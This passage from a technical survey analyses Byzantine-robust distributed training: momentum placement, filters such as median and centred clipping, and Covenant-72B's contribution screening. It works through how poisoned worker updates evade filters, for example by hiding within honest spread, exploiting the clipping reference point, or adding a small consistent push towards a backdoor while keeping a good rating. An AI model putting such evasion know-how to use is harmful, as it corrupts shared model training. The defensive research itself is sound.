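*Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), by the same three authors, repeated the study on a larger scale, with six defences, 736 settings and 3,680 runs. Worker-side momentum raised the accuracy in every case where an attack had lowered the best accuracy by at least 20 per cent, and it recovered at least 20 per cent in more than 60 per cent of those cases.

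### Why a filter needs to know who sent what

El-Mhamdi and colleagues did not prove that training under attack would converge. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) did in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, and they also proved that convergence under attack requires some use of history.

Their negative result applies to any method whose output stays the same when someone shuffles the workers' names within each round, which includes the median, the trimmed mean and most other filters. For any such method, there is a simple bowl-shaped problem on which the error never falls below a multiple of δσ² divided by the bowl's curvature, where δ is the share of Byzantine workers and σ² is the variance of the honest gradients.

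The bound arises because two different situations can produce the same messages. In the first, a fixed group of Byzantine workers, a share δ of the total, adds an amount a to every gradient it sends. In the second, every worker is honest, but the data are uneven, so any gradient has a probability δ of being larger by a. The true mean gradient is δa higher in the second situation than in the first. A method that doesn't use workers' identities receives the same collection of numbers in both situations, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong in at least one of them.

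The noise in the second situation has a variance of about δa². If that variance is capped at σ², then a can be as large as σ/√δ, and the two correct answers differ by up to σ√δ. With one attacker in eight, that is 0.35σ. Squaring the difference and dividing by the curvature gives the bound. Knowing which worker sent each value would distinguish the two situations, because the high values always come from the same workers in the first and from varying workers in the second.

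The formal theorem requires at least 4(1 + log t) Byzantine workers for a run of t rounds. That is more than twenty for 128 rounds, so the theorem does not cover a run with eight workers, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the size of the group. Adding momentum after the filter doesn't help either, because that buffer stores past totals without recording who contributed to them, and shuffling the workers' names leaves it unchanged.

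Worker-side momentum does keep that record, because every worker's past stays in that worker's own vector. In the algorithm of Karimireddy and colleagues, each honest worker's buffer is an average, with weights μ on the old buffer and 1−μ on the new gradient, and the server takes a plain step with the filtered output. As long as the filter's error is proportional to δ and to the spread of its honest inputs, they prove that the average squared length of the true gradient over T rounds shrinks roughly as

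σ √((1/n + δ)/T),

where n is the number of workers. This tends to zero as the run gets longer, so the attackers can delay convergence but can't leave a permanent error. The delay can be considerable. If 5 of 25 workers are Byzantine, the bracket 1/n + δ rises from 0.04 to 0.24, and reaching the same accuracy takes about six times as many rounds, constants aside.

The proof requires a small learning rate and momentum close to one, and 1−μ must shrink in proportion to the learning rate as the run gets longer. With more attackers, the momentum should have a longer memory and the steps should be smaller. For a single poisoned round, however, the calculation favours a shorter memory, because it limits the damage.

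The theorem also assumes, as is usual, that the set of Byzantine workers is fixed. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if the attackers could be different workers in every round, their lower bound would apply to every algorithm and convergence would be impossible. They suggest registering participants in advance, which stops an expelled attacker from returning under a new name. Registration does not protect against a registered worker that changes its behaviour, which is the case Dorfman and colleagues studied.

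### Centred clipping and its reference point

Karimireddy and colleagues found that common filters can fail with no attacker present. The median and related filters return a value near the middle of the honest vectors, which is a poor estimate of their mean when the distribution is lopsided. For one long-tailed distribution, the mean is 1.5 and the median about 1.26, and adding workers doesn't close the gap. When they trained on a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before, models using median-type filters learned only the two most common digits and stopped improving at 75 per cent accuracy. They warn that long tails are typical of language tasks.

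Their replacement, centred clipping, uses the filter's own previous output as a reference point v.

1. The server subtracts v from each worker's vector.
2. If the difference is longer than a radius τ, the server shortens it to τ and keeps its direction.
3. The server averages the differences, adds the average to v and uses the sum as the new output.

Suppose that, for a single weight, v is 1.0 and τ is 0.3. Seven honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, and an eighth worker sends 100. Clipping reduces the eighth worker's difference from v from 99 to 0.3. The eight differences then average 0.05, so the output is 1.05, compared with a mean of 1.01 for the honest workers. Sending 1.3 would have had the same effect as sending 100. Clipping does not discard any honest vector entirely, so rare but genuine gradients still count.

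The quality of the result depends on the reference point v. If v is already within the honest spread, one pass is enough for the guarantee. Otherwise, the server has to repeat the procedure. The guarantee holds for at most 10 per cent Byzantine workers, so it does not cover even one attacker among eight, and its error bound contains a constant of 4,000. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to tighten either number.

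On CIFAR-10, with 25 workers of which 5 were Byzantine (11 for one of the attacks), worker-side momentum generally improved all five filters tested, and centred clipping did best in almost every test. Without momentum, centred clipping also lost a good deal of accuracy to attacks coordinated over time. Its reference point carries history but doesn't record which worker sent which update, so the negative result applies to it too, and the protection against repeated errors comes from the workers' own momentum.

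Attackers who know the reference point can exploit it. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that does this, and it reduced test accuracy on image classification by up to 33 per cent in the cases most favourable to the attacker. The attack worked against centred clipping, trimmed mean and a geometric-median filter. The paper assumes that attackers know the honest clients' data, which is standard but generous to the attackers, and it proposes a new defence that needs about as much computation as centred clipping.

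Özfatura and colleagues accept part of the earlier argument, namely that momentum at the clients reduces the variance and leaves less room to hide an error. But they dispute that good results against the older attacks prove that momentum combined with centred clipping is safe, because those attacks were not designed with either in mind.

### One condition for many filters

In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), Farhadkhani and colleagues object that many of the assumptions behind earlier proofs are unrealistic, and that they differ so much from paper to paper that the results are hard to compare. Their framework, RESAM, again applies momentum at the workers, before the filter, and requires the filter to meet only one condition.

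For every group of n − f workers, where f is the number of Byzantine workers the system has to tolerate, the distance between the filter's output and the group's average must be at most λ times the largest distance between two members of the group, for some fixed λ. The condition has to hold for every group because the server can't tell which one is honest. The error that attackers can cause is then at most λ times the largest distance between two honest workers.

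Momentum reduces the disagreement among honest workers when they draw on the same data. Their momentum vectors average out independent noise and move closer together as training proceeds with small steps, which leaves less room for error. A single convergence theorem then covers many existing filters.

### Smoothing twice

In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026), each worker keeps a running average of its gradients and a second running average of the first. The worker compares the second average with the copy the server already holds and sends only the largest entries of the difference, to save traffic. The server updates its copies, filters them and takes a plain step.

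They prove that when each new gradient has a small weight, smoothing twice leaves about half the variance that single momentum does. With a weight of 0.1, equivalent to μ = 0.9, the variance falls to about 1/38 of the original instead of 1/19.

Much of this gain comes from a longer memory. The gradients in a single buffer at μ = 0.9 are on average 9 rounds old, and those in the double buffer are 18. A single buffer with μ of about 0.947 would match the double buffer's average age and already reduce the variance to 1/37. This comparison covers only the noise, but Li and colleagues also designed their method to control compression error, and they prove that it approaches a stationary point without large batches.

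In a second version, each worker also corrects its old gradients for how the weights have moved since it computed them. Halving the permitted gradient length then takes eight times as many iterations, compared with sixteen times as many in the basic version.

Both versions leave an error floor of κζ², which again depends on the filter and on how much the honest workers' data differ. Such a floor is unavoidable, and the method matches the known lower bound.

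### Unlike data

Momentum averages out noise because noise changes from round to round. A lasting difference between two workers' data shifts their gradients the same way every round, so averaging does not reduce it. If noise and data differences each contribute a variance of 1, the total is 2 without momentum and 1/19 + 1, or about 1.05, at μ = 0.9. The variance an attacker can hide in therefore falls by about half, rather than by a factor of 19 as it would with noise alone. Raising μ to 0.99 would reduce it by only another 5 per cent.

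An attacker can then choose a vector that an honest worker with unusual data might send, and send it every round. A longer history doesn't expose the attacker, because such a worker would leave the same kind of record.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, argue for moving momentum from the workers to the server. They note that the proofs for worker-side momentum assume the workers have the same data, and that when the data differ, the workers' momentum buffers drift apart, which can break the filter. Their algorithm, Byrd-NAFL, uses Nesterov momentum on the server, and the workers keep nothing between rounds. It applies momentum in the same place and updates the model in the same form as DiLoCo with a filter added, although its workers normally send single gradients.

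The theory of Xu and colleagues doesn't show that momentum in this position strengthens the filter. After K rounds, the average squared gradient is at most

2(1−μ)Δ/(ρηK) + Lφc₂η/((1−μ)ρ), with φ = (2μ² − μ + 1)/(1−μ).

In the first term, Δ is the loss still to be removed at the start, and ρ describes how well the filter's output agrees with the true gradient. This term fades with time. The second term is a floor. It depends on c₂, the noise and attack error that the filter lets through, and L, a limit on how sharply the loss curves. At μ = 0.9 and an unchanged η, the first term is a tenth of its value without momentum, and the floor is 172 times higher. If η falls so that the effective rate η/(1−μ) stays the same, the first term doesn't change, but the floor is still 17 times higher. These are upper limits, and the real error may be far below them. Xu and colleagues conclude that momentum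 can't lower the floor set by the filter, and that their method inherits the filter's resilience.

Their case for the method therefore comes from experiments. On CIFAR-10, with 20 or 30 per cent of the 40 workers Byzantine, Byrd-NAFL converged fastest and reached the highest peak accuracy in every test with evenly distributed data. In those tests, the worker-side methods were more resilient than plain SGD or classical momentum at the server. When the workers held different kinds of data, the ranking changed and the worker-side methods deteriorated most. Under an attack designed to exploit these differences, Byrd-NAFL led the next best method by 13.8 percentage points with 20 per cent of workers Byzantine and by 10.2 points with 30 per cent. On a sentiment-analysis task with a small transformer, it reached 76.9 per cent accuracy under an attack that reverses the gradient's sign, against about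 73 per cent for the best alternative.

Part of this lead may come from a larger effective step. On MNIST, the tuned settings gave Byrd-NAFL an effective learning rate of 0.2 and plain SGD a rate of 0.01. The search for SGD included rates up to 0.1, but rates above 0.01 did worse. All the tuning used the sign-reversing attack, which is also one of the attacks in the comparison.

Too much momentum made results worse. In tests on MNIST with η fixed at 0.01, μ = 0.95 gave the best results, 0.99 caused oscillations under the sign-reversing attack, and 0.999 reduced accuracy to chance even without an attacker. On the sentiment task, lowering μ from 0.95 to zero on a cosine schedule stabilised the late part of training and improved accuracy under all three attacks.

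Momentum also failed to make unsuitable filters work. Xu and colleagues usually used Krum, which selects the gradient closest to its neighbours. Its accuracy collapsed under an attack that hides small errors within the normal variation among honest workers, and so did that of the trimmed mean. Only centred clipping reached high accuracy under all four of the attacks they tested that were built to evade such defences. The tests closest to DiLoCo's rounds used five local steps between exchanges. In those, no robust filter's accuracy collapsed when all workers took part, although Krum's levelled off at about 90 per cent.

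### Backdoors

Most of this evidence is about general damage, measured by accuracy on ordinary test data. Karimireddy and colleagues explicitly exclude backdoors, which they treat as a separate problem.

A 2025 study of federated learning tested how honest clients' training settings affect a backdoor. Raising these clients' local momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 made the trigger work less often and the backdoor disappear sooner after the attack. It also lowered accuracy on the main task, which makes it harder to tell whether high momentum resists backdoors in particular or impairs learning in general. This momentum belongs to the optimizer that each client runs during local training, which is AdamW in DiLoCo, so the result is not direct evidence about outer momentum.

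## Whether momentum is applied before or after the filter

Most of the evidence for momentum as a defence is about worker-side momentum, whereas DiLoCo's outer momentum is server-side. The two algorithms differ only when there is a filter.

### The two orders

Let F be the rule that combines the workers' vectors, and let s_t^(i) be the pseudo-gradient of worker i in round t. DiLoCo with a filter combines first and accumulates afterwards:

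s_t = F(s_t^(1), …, s_t^(W))

b_t = μ b_(t−1) + s_t

w_(t+1) = w_t − η(μ b_t + s_t)

With worker-side momentum, each worker accumulates its own pseudo-gradients, and F combines the results:

b_t^(i) = μ b_(t−1)^(i) + s_t^(i)

d_t^(i) = μ b_t^(i) + s_t^(i)

w_(t+1) = w_t − η F(d_t^(1), …, d_t^(W))

If F is the plain average, both versions produce the same weights in every round. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) prove this for DiLoCo in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. They show by induction that if all buffers start at zero, the average of the workers' buffers always equals DiLoCo's shared buffer. They also trained a 512-million-parameter model both ways. The final loss was 2.760 with the shared buffer and 2.759 with separate ones, compared with 2.868 without outer momentum. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) also relies on DiLoCo's outer step being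 linear in the pseudo-gradient, which lets workers take the outer step first and average afterwards.

With a median filter, applying momentum before or after the filter can give different results, even when every worker is honest. Suppose three workers send 0, 0 and 3 in one round and 0, 3 and 0 in the next, with no momentum decay. The median is 0 in both rounds, so filtering first gives a total of 0. The workers' own totals are 0, 3 and 3, so accumulating first gives a median of 3. Averaging gives 2 in either order.

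### A crude attack

If seven workers send 1 for some weight in every round and an eighth sends −20 once, the average in that round is −1.625 instead of 1, an error of −2.625. With η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9, the error eventually moves the weight by 2.625 × η/(1 − μ), or about 18.4, while steady honest training moves it by 7 per round. Without momentum, the figures are 1.84 and 0.7. In both cases, the attack sets the weight back by about 2.6 rounds of honest progress.

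When an attack is this conspicuous, a median removes the error entirely in either order. If the filter comes first, its inputs are seven 1s and a −20, and it returns 1. If momentum comes first, the honest workers all send 10 once their buffers have filled, the attacker sends a far lower value, and the median is 10.

### An error inside the spread

Applying momentum before the filter gives a different result from applying it after when the attacker stays within the disagreement among honest workers. Assume that honest pseudo-gradients for one weight have a steady mean G plus noise with standard deviation σ, independent between workers and between rounds, and that the filter lets through an error of half the spread of the vectors it receives. The second assumption matches the usual guarantees, which limit the error in proportion to that spread.

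If the filter comes first, an error of 0.5σ enters the buffer. Its total effect is 7 × 0.5σ = 3.5σ, spread over many rounds.

If momentum comes first, the filter receives the vectors d_t^(i), and the attacker can hide in their spread instead:

1. The newest pseudo-gradient counts 1+μ = 1.9 times in d, and older ones count 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 times and so on.
2. Independent noise adds by variance, so the variance of d is σ² × (3.61 + 3.45), and its spread is 2.66σ.
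3. Half of that spread is 1.33σ, and the outer learning rate reduces it to a push of 0.93σ.

With classical momentum, which *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* analyses, the spread is 2.29σ and the push is 0.80σ. Nesterov momentum averages out slightly less noise because it gives the newest pseudo-gradient more weight.

When momentum is applied before the filter, the whole 0.93σ push arrives in the poisoned round, and no shared buffer repeats it. This is more than the 0.67σ that gets through in that round when the filter comes first. But by the end of the next round, filtering first has let through a total of 0.95σ, and most of its 3.5σ is still to come.

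The difference persists if the attacker sends such an error in every round. Each step eventually contains 3.5σ of error with the filter first and 0.93σ with momentum first, while honest training contributes 7G in both cases. Applying momentum on the workers, before the filter, therefore reduces the damage relative to progress by a factor of 3.8 rather than rescaling both equally.

The gain disappears if the spread comes from lasting differences in the workers' data, because momentum doesn't average those out. A lasting spread of ζ grows tenfold in the workers' momentum buffers, so the attacker can push by 0.7 × 5ζ = 3.5ζ in a single round. Filtering before momentum allows the same total push, but over more rounds.

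### When faults move from worker to worker

The worker-side order can also do worse. Suppose eight workers have full momentum buffers and normally send 1, but each round a temporary hardware fault makes a different worker send −20. A median applied before momentum gets only one outlier per round, so it returns 1 every time and no error enters DiLoCo's shared buffer.

With momentum on the workers, a fault stays in the buffer of the worker where it occurred. By the fifth round, five of the eight buffers contain a −20. The three clean workers send 10, while the other five send between −2.4 and −29.9. The median is −3.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction even though seven of the eight fresh pseudo-gradients are correct.

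Dorfman and colleagues described this danger for workers that switch between honest and faulty behavior. After a single fault, the discrepancy left in a worker's momentum buffer takes 29 rounds to fall below the size of one ordinary pseudo-gradient. An honest worker could clear its own buffer if it detected the fault. A server could do so only if it stored the buffers itself, and it would then need a rule for deciding which histories to trust.

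The better order depends on the expected fault. Applying momentum on the workers, before the filter, works better when a fixed minority of workers sends small, consistent errors. Filtering first works better when the errors are large and come from different workers over time, since the filter can catch each one when it appears.

### What the assumptions leave out

The factor of 3.8 requires several rounds of history, a steady honest direction and noise that averages out. DiLoCo strains all of these.

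The table shows how history affects an honest worker's vector d, with direction in units of G and spread in units of σ.

| Rounds in the buffer | Steady part of d | Spread of d | Spread relative to steady part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 8.9 | 2.6 | 0.30 |
| many | 10 | 2.7 | 0.27 |

Momentum with a memory of about ten rounds thus takes about twenty rounds to deliver most of its benefit. That is about a sixth of the original DiLoCo run, which had 128 rounds. Covenant-72B had passed 110,000 inner steps by the late stages of training, at 30 steps per round, so twenty rounds are less than 1 per cent of that run. The shortage of rounds is therefore mainly a problem for small experiments.

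Alignment between workers' pseudo-gradients is harder to dismiss. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), which studied a version of DiLoCo that synchronizes the model in pieces, measured the cosine similarity between them. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.) The similarity began at about 0.1, stayed near zero for most of training and ended at about −0.1. Larger models had lower values overall.

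If the workers differ only by noise, a cosine of 0.1 means that the noise variance is about nine times the squared length of the shared mean. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* requires the variance to be less than a seventh of the squared mean for a median over eight workers with one attacker. Full Nesterov buffers would reduce the ratio from 9 to about 0.64, which is still more than four times too high, and the starting ratio is much higher during the long stretch when the cosine is near zero. Worker-side momentum could still help in practice, as it did in image classification, but it looks unlikely to meet the condition for the formal guarantee. The noise model can't explain the negative cosines at the end, because independent noise around a shared mean can't make workers disagree systematically.

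These measurements compare workers within a round. For momentum, what also matters is whether one worker's pseudo-gradients point the same way from one round to the next, and published values for DiLoCo are hard to find. Theory gives some guidance. *Exploiting Correlations in Federated Learning* (2026) derives how the gradient changes after one step of size γ in linear regression:

g_(t+1) = (I − γA) g_t

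Here A is the curvature matrix of the loss. When steps are small and curvature is low, the gradient barely changes, so successive gradients align. Long steps along directions of high curvature shrink the gradient or reverse it.

Each DiLoCo round is a long step. If the workers cover the entire distance to the minimum in some direction within one round, the standard outer settings overshoot, and successive pseudo-gradients in that direction are 1, −0.33 and −0.46. Because the sign changes, much of the signal cancels in each worker's momentum buffer. In a direction where the workers cover only 1 per cent of the distance, the pseudo-gradients barely change from round to round and the buffer works as intended. Worker-side momentum would therefore protect slow, flat directions better than steep ones.

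The experiments on worker-side momentum show a similar limit. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* reports that the straightness of the honest gradients was positive and rising for about a dozen steps, then oscillated between positive and negative. It recommends setting μ as high and the learning rate as low as training without an attacker allows. DiLoCo operators choose η for speed, and the best value rises with the length of the round, so following this advice would slow their training.

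The closest published measurement of worker-held outer buffers comes from Sarfi and colleagues. They compared each worker's buffer with a shared reference buffer over the first 20 rounds and found an average cosine of at least 0.75, even though they removed the largest 25 per cent of each worker's entries after every round. With eight workers, a cosine of 0.75 corresponds to a variance about equal to the squared mean, if the reference is close to the average of the workers' buffers. That ratio of one is far better than the other study's nine, but still seven times the limit for the median. The gap between the two ratios doesn't measure what momentum contributed, because the studies used different models and round lengths, and updates agree most early in training.

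Noise in pseudo-gradients also behaves differently from noise in single gradients. *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients* (Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) shows that its variance grows with how far the weights still are from the minimum after earlier outer steps, so it doesn't average out over the rounds. A poisoned round that displaces the weights could therefore make honest workers disagree more in the following rounds, which would make the attacker harder to detect.

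Their analysis also exposes a cost of filtering that doesn't depend on the order. For small outer steps, their condition for stable training is

ηκ/((1−μ)W) < 1,

where κ measures the noise in a round and W is the number of workers whose pseudo-gradients the server averages. A filter that selects a single worker's vector gives up the division by W. With eight workers, the largest stable effective outer rate could then fall by up to a factor of eight. The derivation assumes a quadratic loss and plain SGD as the inner optimizer, although Sharma and colleagues also tested the predicted trends on language models of up to 1 billion parameters.

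### Moving DiLoCo's momentum to the workers

Moving the momentum to the workers is easy in itself. Kallusky and colleagues count two extra vectors the size of the model for the outer step: the momentum buffer and a second copy of the weights. Typical DiLoCo implementations already keep a copy of the outer momentum buffer on every worker, as Sarfi and colleagues note, so letting those copies differ takes no additional memory.

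The order changes what the operator can check. When momentum is applied after the filter, the workers hold identical buffers, so any worker can compare its copy with the others' or download a replacement after a crash. When momentum is applied before the filter, each worker's buffer is private and there is no second copy to compare it with. A Byzantine worker need not even keep a buffer, so it can send −20 in one round and an ordinary d in the next, with nothing carried over from the earlier round.

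The operator could prevent this by collecting raw pseudo-gradients and maintaining every worker's buffer itself. Nobody could then erase a bad round from the record. The operator would have to store one full vector per worker. At 32 bits per number, a single buffer for a 72-billion-parameter model takes 288 gigabytes, and twenty take almost 6 terabytes.

The usual all-reduce also won't work with either order, because a median needs each worker's vector separately and all-reduce only returns them combined. Gathering eight uncompressed vectors instead multiplies the traffic that DiLoCo is designed to reduce.

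A filter may also treat honest workers who join late as outliers, because their momentum buffers start empty. A newcomer's first vector has length 1.9, compared with 10 for an established worker. Multiplying the newcomer's vector by 5.3 in the first round, and by less in later ones, would correct its length, but its noise would still be 3.8 times that of an established worker. Relaxing the filter for newcomers would give attackers a reason to keep rejoining under new names. A newcomer could instead start its buffer from a copy of the filter's recent output, which would make its vectors look normal immediately, but it would also inherit any error that had already passed the filter.

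Nesterov momentum on the workers may not reduce the noise enough by itself. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) applies Nesterov's acceleration at each node, before the filter, and still needs larger batches to reduce the variance. A DiLoCo pseudo-gradient already draws on H batches, which may provide part of that reduction. But the pseudo-gradients in *Streaming DiLoCo* also drew on H batches, and their cosine similarities were still low.

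### Workers who are sometimes absent

Filtering depends on honest workers sending most of the vectors the filter receives. If only some workers report in each round, this condition can fail even when attackers are a small minority of all workers.

For example, if the server draws five workers at random from a large pool in which 20 per cent are Byzantine, the chance that at least three of the five are Byzantine is 5.8 per cent. Over 128 rounds this would happen about seven times. If the filter comes before momentum, whatever the majority sends in such a round enters DiLoCo's shared momentum buffer and affects updates for many rounds. Worker-side momentum doesn't help on its own, because most of the updates reaching the filter are still Byzantine.

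Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, solve this by having the server remember absent workers. Their algorithm, DeMoA, stores one momentum vector m^(i) for each worker and updates it in every round:

- if worker i takes part, m_t^(i) = (1 − αp) m_(t−1)^(i) + α g_t^(i);
- if it is absent, m_t^(i) = (1 − αp) m_(t−1)^(i).

Here g is the worker's new gradient, α sets its weight, and p is the probability that a worker takes part. The server then filters all the stored vectors, fresh and old, and takes a plain step with the result. The share of filtered vectors that come from Byzantine workers therefore never exceeds those workers' share of the whole pool.

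The factor 1 − αp applies to every worker, whether or not it takes part in the round. The more obvious choice, applying 1 − α only to workers that take part, gives the same expected vector but makes the decay random. This adds variance proportional to the squared length of the stored vector, and an attacker could use that extra noise to conceal an attack.

DeMoA reached the best accuracy in CIFAR-10 tests where existing methods failed, with 20 per cent of workers Byzantine and 10 per cent taking part in each round. It requires no extra communication. Otsuka and colleagues criticize two earlier approaches for needing either very high participation or very large batches.

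DiLoCo could use such a method. Under the default settings of *Decoupled DiLoCo*, the synchronizer can proceed when a single worker has reported, and a filter could compare that worker's pseudo-gradient with the stored vectors. This works only if the stored vectors remain roughly correct. Otsuka and colleagues rely on small steps and short absences for this, and their theorem limits the step size in proportion to p. At 10 per cent participation, a worker is absent for about nine rounds between appearances, and DiLoCo's weights may move a long way in that time. In the experiments on late updates, stale pseudo-gradients combined with outer momentum could make training diverge. DeMoA avoids part of that danger because it adds no momentum after the filter. But nobody has shown that nine-round-old pseudo-gradients are good enough evidence of what an honest worker would send now.

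DeMoA also assumes a fixed list of workers, all of which take part in the first round. It fills in for a worker that is temporarily absent but has no way to handle a new one.

### SparseLoCo's accumulator

The largest open training run avoided the question of order by dropping the shared momentum buffer. Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, the optimizer that Sarfi and colleagues designed to send far less data than DiLoCo. In each round:

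1. A worker multiplies its private accumulator by β and adds its new pseudo-gradient.
2. It selects the largest entries, rounds them to a few bits and sends them.
3. It subtracts what it sent and keeps the remainder for later rounds.
4. The workers average the messages and take a plain outer step, without momentum.

Engineers call this error feedback because the accumulator carries the compression error forward. Covenant-72B used β = 0.95 and sent 64 of every 4,096 entries.

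The accumulator resembles worker-side momentum while it holds unsent content. If every round pushes a weight in the same direction, its entry in the accumulator grows until it is large enough to send, while random pushes partly cancel. Sending removes the content, so a unit of pseudo-gradient leaves the accumulator at most once, whereas DiLoCo's momentum buffer applies the same unit repeatedly. With an outer learning rate of 1, a false message moves the weights only once, by its share of one average, and no stored push remains after its sender is expelled.

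In the published comparison, SparseLoCo trained no more slowly than DiLoCo, even though honest messages also act only once. For the 512-million-parameter model with eight workers and H = 15, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.70 while sending about 3 per cent of the entries, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for ordinary AdamW training. At 2 billion parameters the gap was smaller, with SparseLoCo at 2.36 and DiLoCo at 2.37. Sending too little gave a worse result (2.79 at 0.78 per cent of entries), and sending everything turns the method into DiLoCo without outer momentum. Two of the four authors work at Covenant AI, the company behind the 72-billion-parameter run, so independent replication would make the numbers more convincing.

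When the team kept DiLoCo's shared momentum buffer and compressed the messages by sending only the largest entries, the loss rose sharply as the messages became sparser. They suspect that the buffer preserves the directions of the few large components, which then dominate later updates. If so, the persistence that makes a poisoned round last also hurt honest training.

Small messages make it practical to deliver every worker's vector separately. In the 512-million-parameter experiment, a SparseLoCo message took 17 megabytes and a DiLoCo pseudo-gradient took 512, so even eight SparseLoCo messages are much smaller than one pseudo-gradient. But the usual filters work poorly on these messages. If twenty workers each choose one entry in 64 independently, each weight receives a value from only 0.3 workers on average. A coordinate-wise median would then be zero almost everywhere, because most workers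 sent nothing for any given weight. Honest workers' choices overlap more than chance would predict, but the median can be nonzero only where about half of them choose the same entry.

More workers would make attackers easier to outvote, but they raise the loss under both methods. With H = 50, going from 8 to 32 workers raised DiLoCo's loss from 2.81 to 2.93 and SparseLoCo's loss, at its best setting, from 2.78 to 2.88.

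### How Covenant-72B screened contributions

Lidin and colleagues screened whole contributions, using a system called Gauntlet. A validator, which is a separate participant that judges submissions, combines several tests:

- It applies a worker's contribution to the model and measures how the loss changes on small batches of data. To save computation, it tests only some workers in each round.
- It keeps a running skill rating for every worker, so that one lucky or unlucky batch has limited influence.
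- It checks all workers for basic faults, such as having fallen out of step with the shared model.
- It compares the improvement on the data assigned to a worker with the improvement on other data. A worker whose contribution helps more on the other data gets a negative score, since it may have copied someone else's work.

Up to 20 of the highest-scoring workers contribute to the round. The system then scales their messages relative to the median length, so no worker can dominate by sending a very large vector. In the crude attack above, this kind of scaling would reduce −20 to −1 and the error in the average from 2.6 to 0.25.

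Scaling a worker's message doesn't restrict its direction. An average of 16.9 workers contributed per round. If their messages were equally long and nearly at right angles to one another, one worker's contribution to the average would be about a quarter as long as the average itself.

Gauntlet's skill rating provides some of the history that Karimireddy and colleagues proved necessary, because it ties past behaviour to a particular worker. The rating measures how useful the worker's contributions were but not their direction, so a worker that reduces the loss in every round while adding a small, consistent push towards a backdoor could keep an excellent rating.

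The loss test is more informative without outer momentum. In SparseLoCo, a selected message acts in only one round, so a test that applies it once covers its direct effect. In DiLoCo at the usual settings, the first step after the test would apply only 19 per cent of the message's total update, and the validator would have to judge the rest in advance.

The run also shows that training with worker-held memory can work despite heavy turnover. Workers joined and left freely, and at least 70 contributed over time, yet training still produced a competitive model. SparseLoCo averages the messages, so a newcomer with an empty accumulator doesn't need to send messages similar to those of established workers, as it would under a median.

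The run is much weaker evidence of security. On average, 24.4 workers submitted contributions each round, and more than seven of those contributions went unused. Lidin and colleagues attribute this to the limit on contributors, failed checks and low quality, but do not say how many workers were malicious. The main experiments in both papers measure loss, benchmark accuracy and communication, and none includes a deliberate attacker. They show that training without a shared momentum buffer works at scale, but not how well it resists poisoning.

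## Whether honest workers undo the push

The total of 7e assumes that honest workers keep sending the pseudo-gradients they would have sent without the attack. But they start the next round from displaced weights, and if the displacement has increased the loss, their training moves the weights back. The outcome depends on how fast this correction is compared with the movement the momentum buffer is still adding.

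### Push and pull in one direction

Consider a direction in which one round of honest training removes a fraction D of any displacement. Sharma and colleagues describe such a direction with two variables, the displacement of the shared weights and the content of the buffer. Let x_t be the displacement at the start of round t, compared with a run that had no attack, and let b_t now stand for only the part of the buffer that differs between the two runs. Then

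b_t = μ b_(t−1) + D x_t

x_(t+1) = x_t − η(μ b_t + D x_t)

These are the two lines of DiLoCo's outer step, with D x_t (the honest workers' reaction) in place of the pseudo-gradient. Putting the first line into the second gives

x_(t+1) = (1 − η(1+μ)D) x_t − ημ² b_(t−1).

The first term is the displacement after the honest workers' newest correction, and the second is what the old buffer adds. A poisoned round leaves e in the buffer and displaces the weights by 1.33e in the opposite direction to e. The figures below count displacement in the direction of the push as positive, so a negative figure means the weights have overshot their proper place.

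At η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9, the fraction D makes a great difference.

With D = 1, honest workers cover the whole distance back in a single round. The displacement is 1.33e after the poisoned round, then 0.13e, −0.29e, −0.20e and −0.04e after the next four. It shrinks unevenly, by about half per round on average, and is nearly gone after five rounds.

With D = 0.05, the buffer at first moves the weights away faster than the workers bring them back, so the displacement grows to 2.5e after the sixth round before it falls. The workers' corrections also accumulate in the buffer, and they carry the weights past their proper place in the seventeenth round and as far as −0.74e in the twenty-third.

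With D = 0, nothing pulls back. The displacement approaches 7e and stays there.

The table adds two intermediate cases and compares the speed of repair with that of a run at the same η without momentum, where the displacement starts at 0.7e and only shrinks. For directions that overshoot, the halving time is how long the swings take to halve in size.

| D | Largest displacement | Reached after round | Halves every (rounds) | Halves every, without momentum |
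|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33e | 1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 2.5e | 6 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 4.1e | 12 | 12 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 6.1e | 27 | 93 | 990 |
| 0 | 7e | in the limit | never | never |

Momentum enlarges the error in every row, but in slow directions it also speeds up the repair, because the honest workers' corrections pass through the same buffer. If someone poisoned the first round of a 128-round run, a direction with D = 0.001 would still be off by 3.1e at the end.

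D depends on the length of the round. If one inner step removes 0.01 per cent of a displacement, 500 steps remove 4.9 per cent and 30 steps remove 0.3 per cent. Along the same direction, the error would then grow to about 2.5e with the original DiLoCo settings and to 5.3e with the short rounds of Charles and colleagues.

### Damage that training can feel

In the usual quadratic approximation, a displacement x along a direction of curvature h raises the loss by hx²/2 and produces a gradient of hx. Honest workers therefore correct a displacement most strongly in the directions where it raises the loss most. Their updates tend to undo general damage to the loss, provided the outer step is stable.

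For a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in honest data, D is close to zero and the total of 7e is a fair estimate, but it is too high in most other directions.

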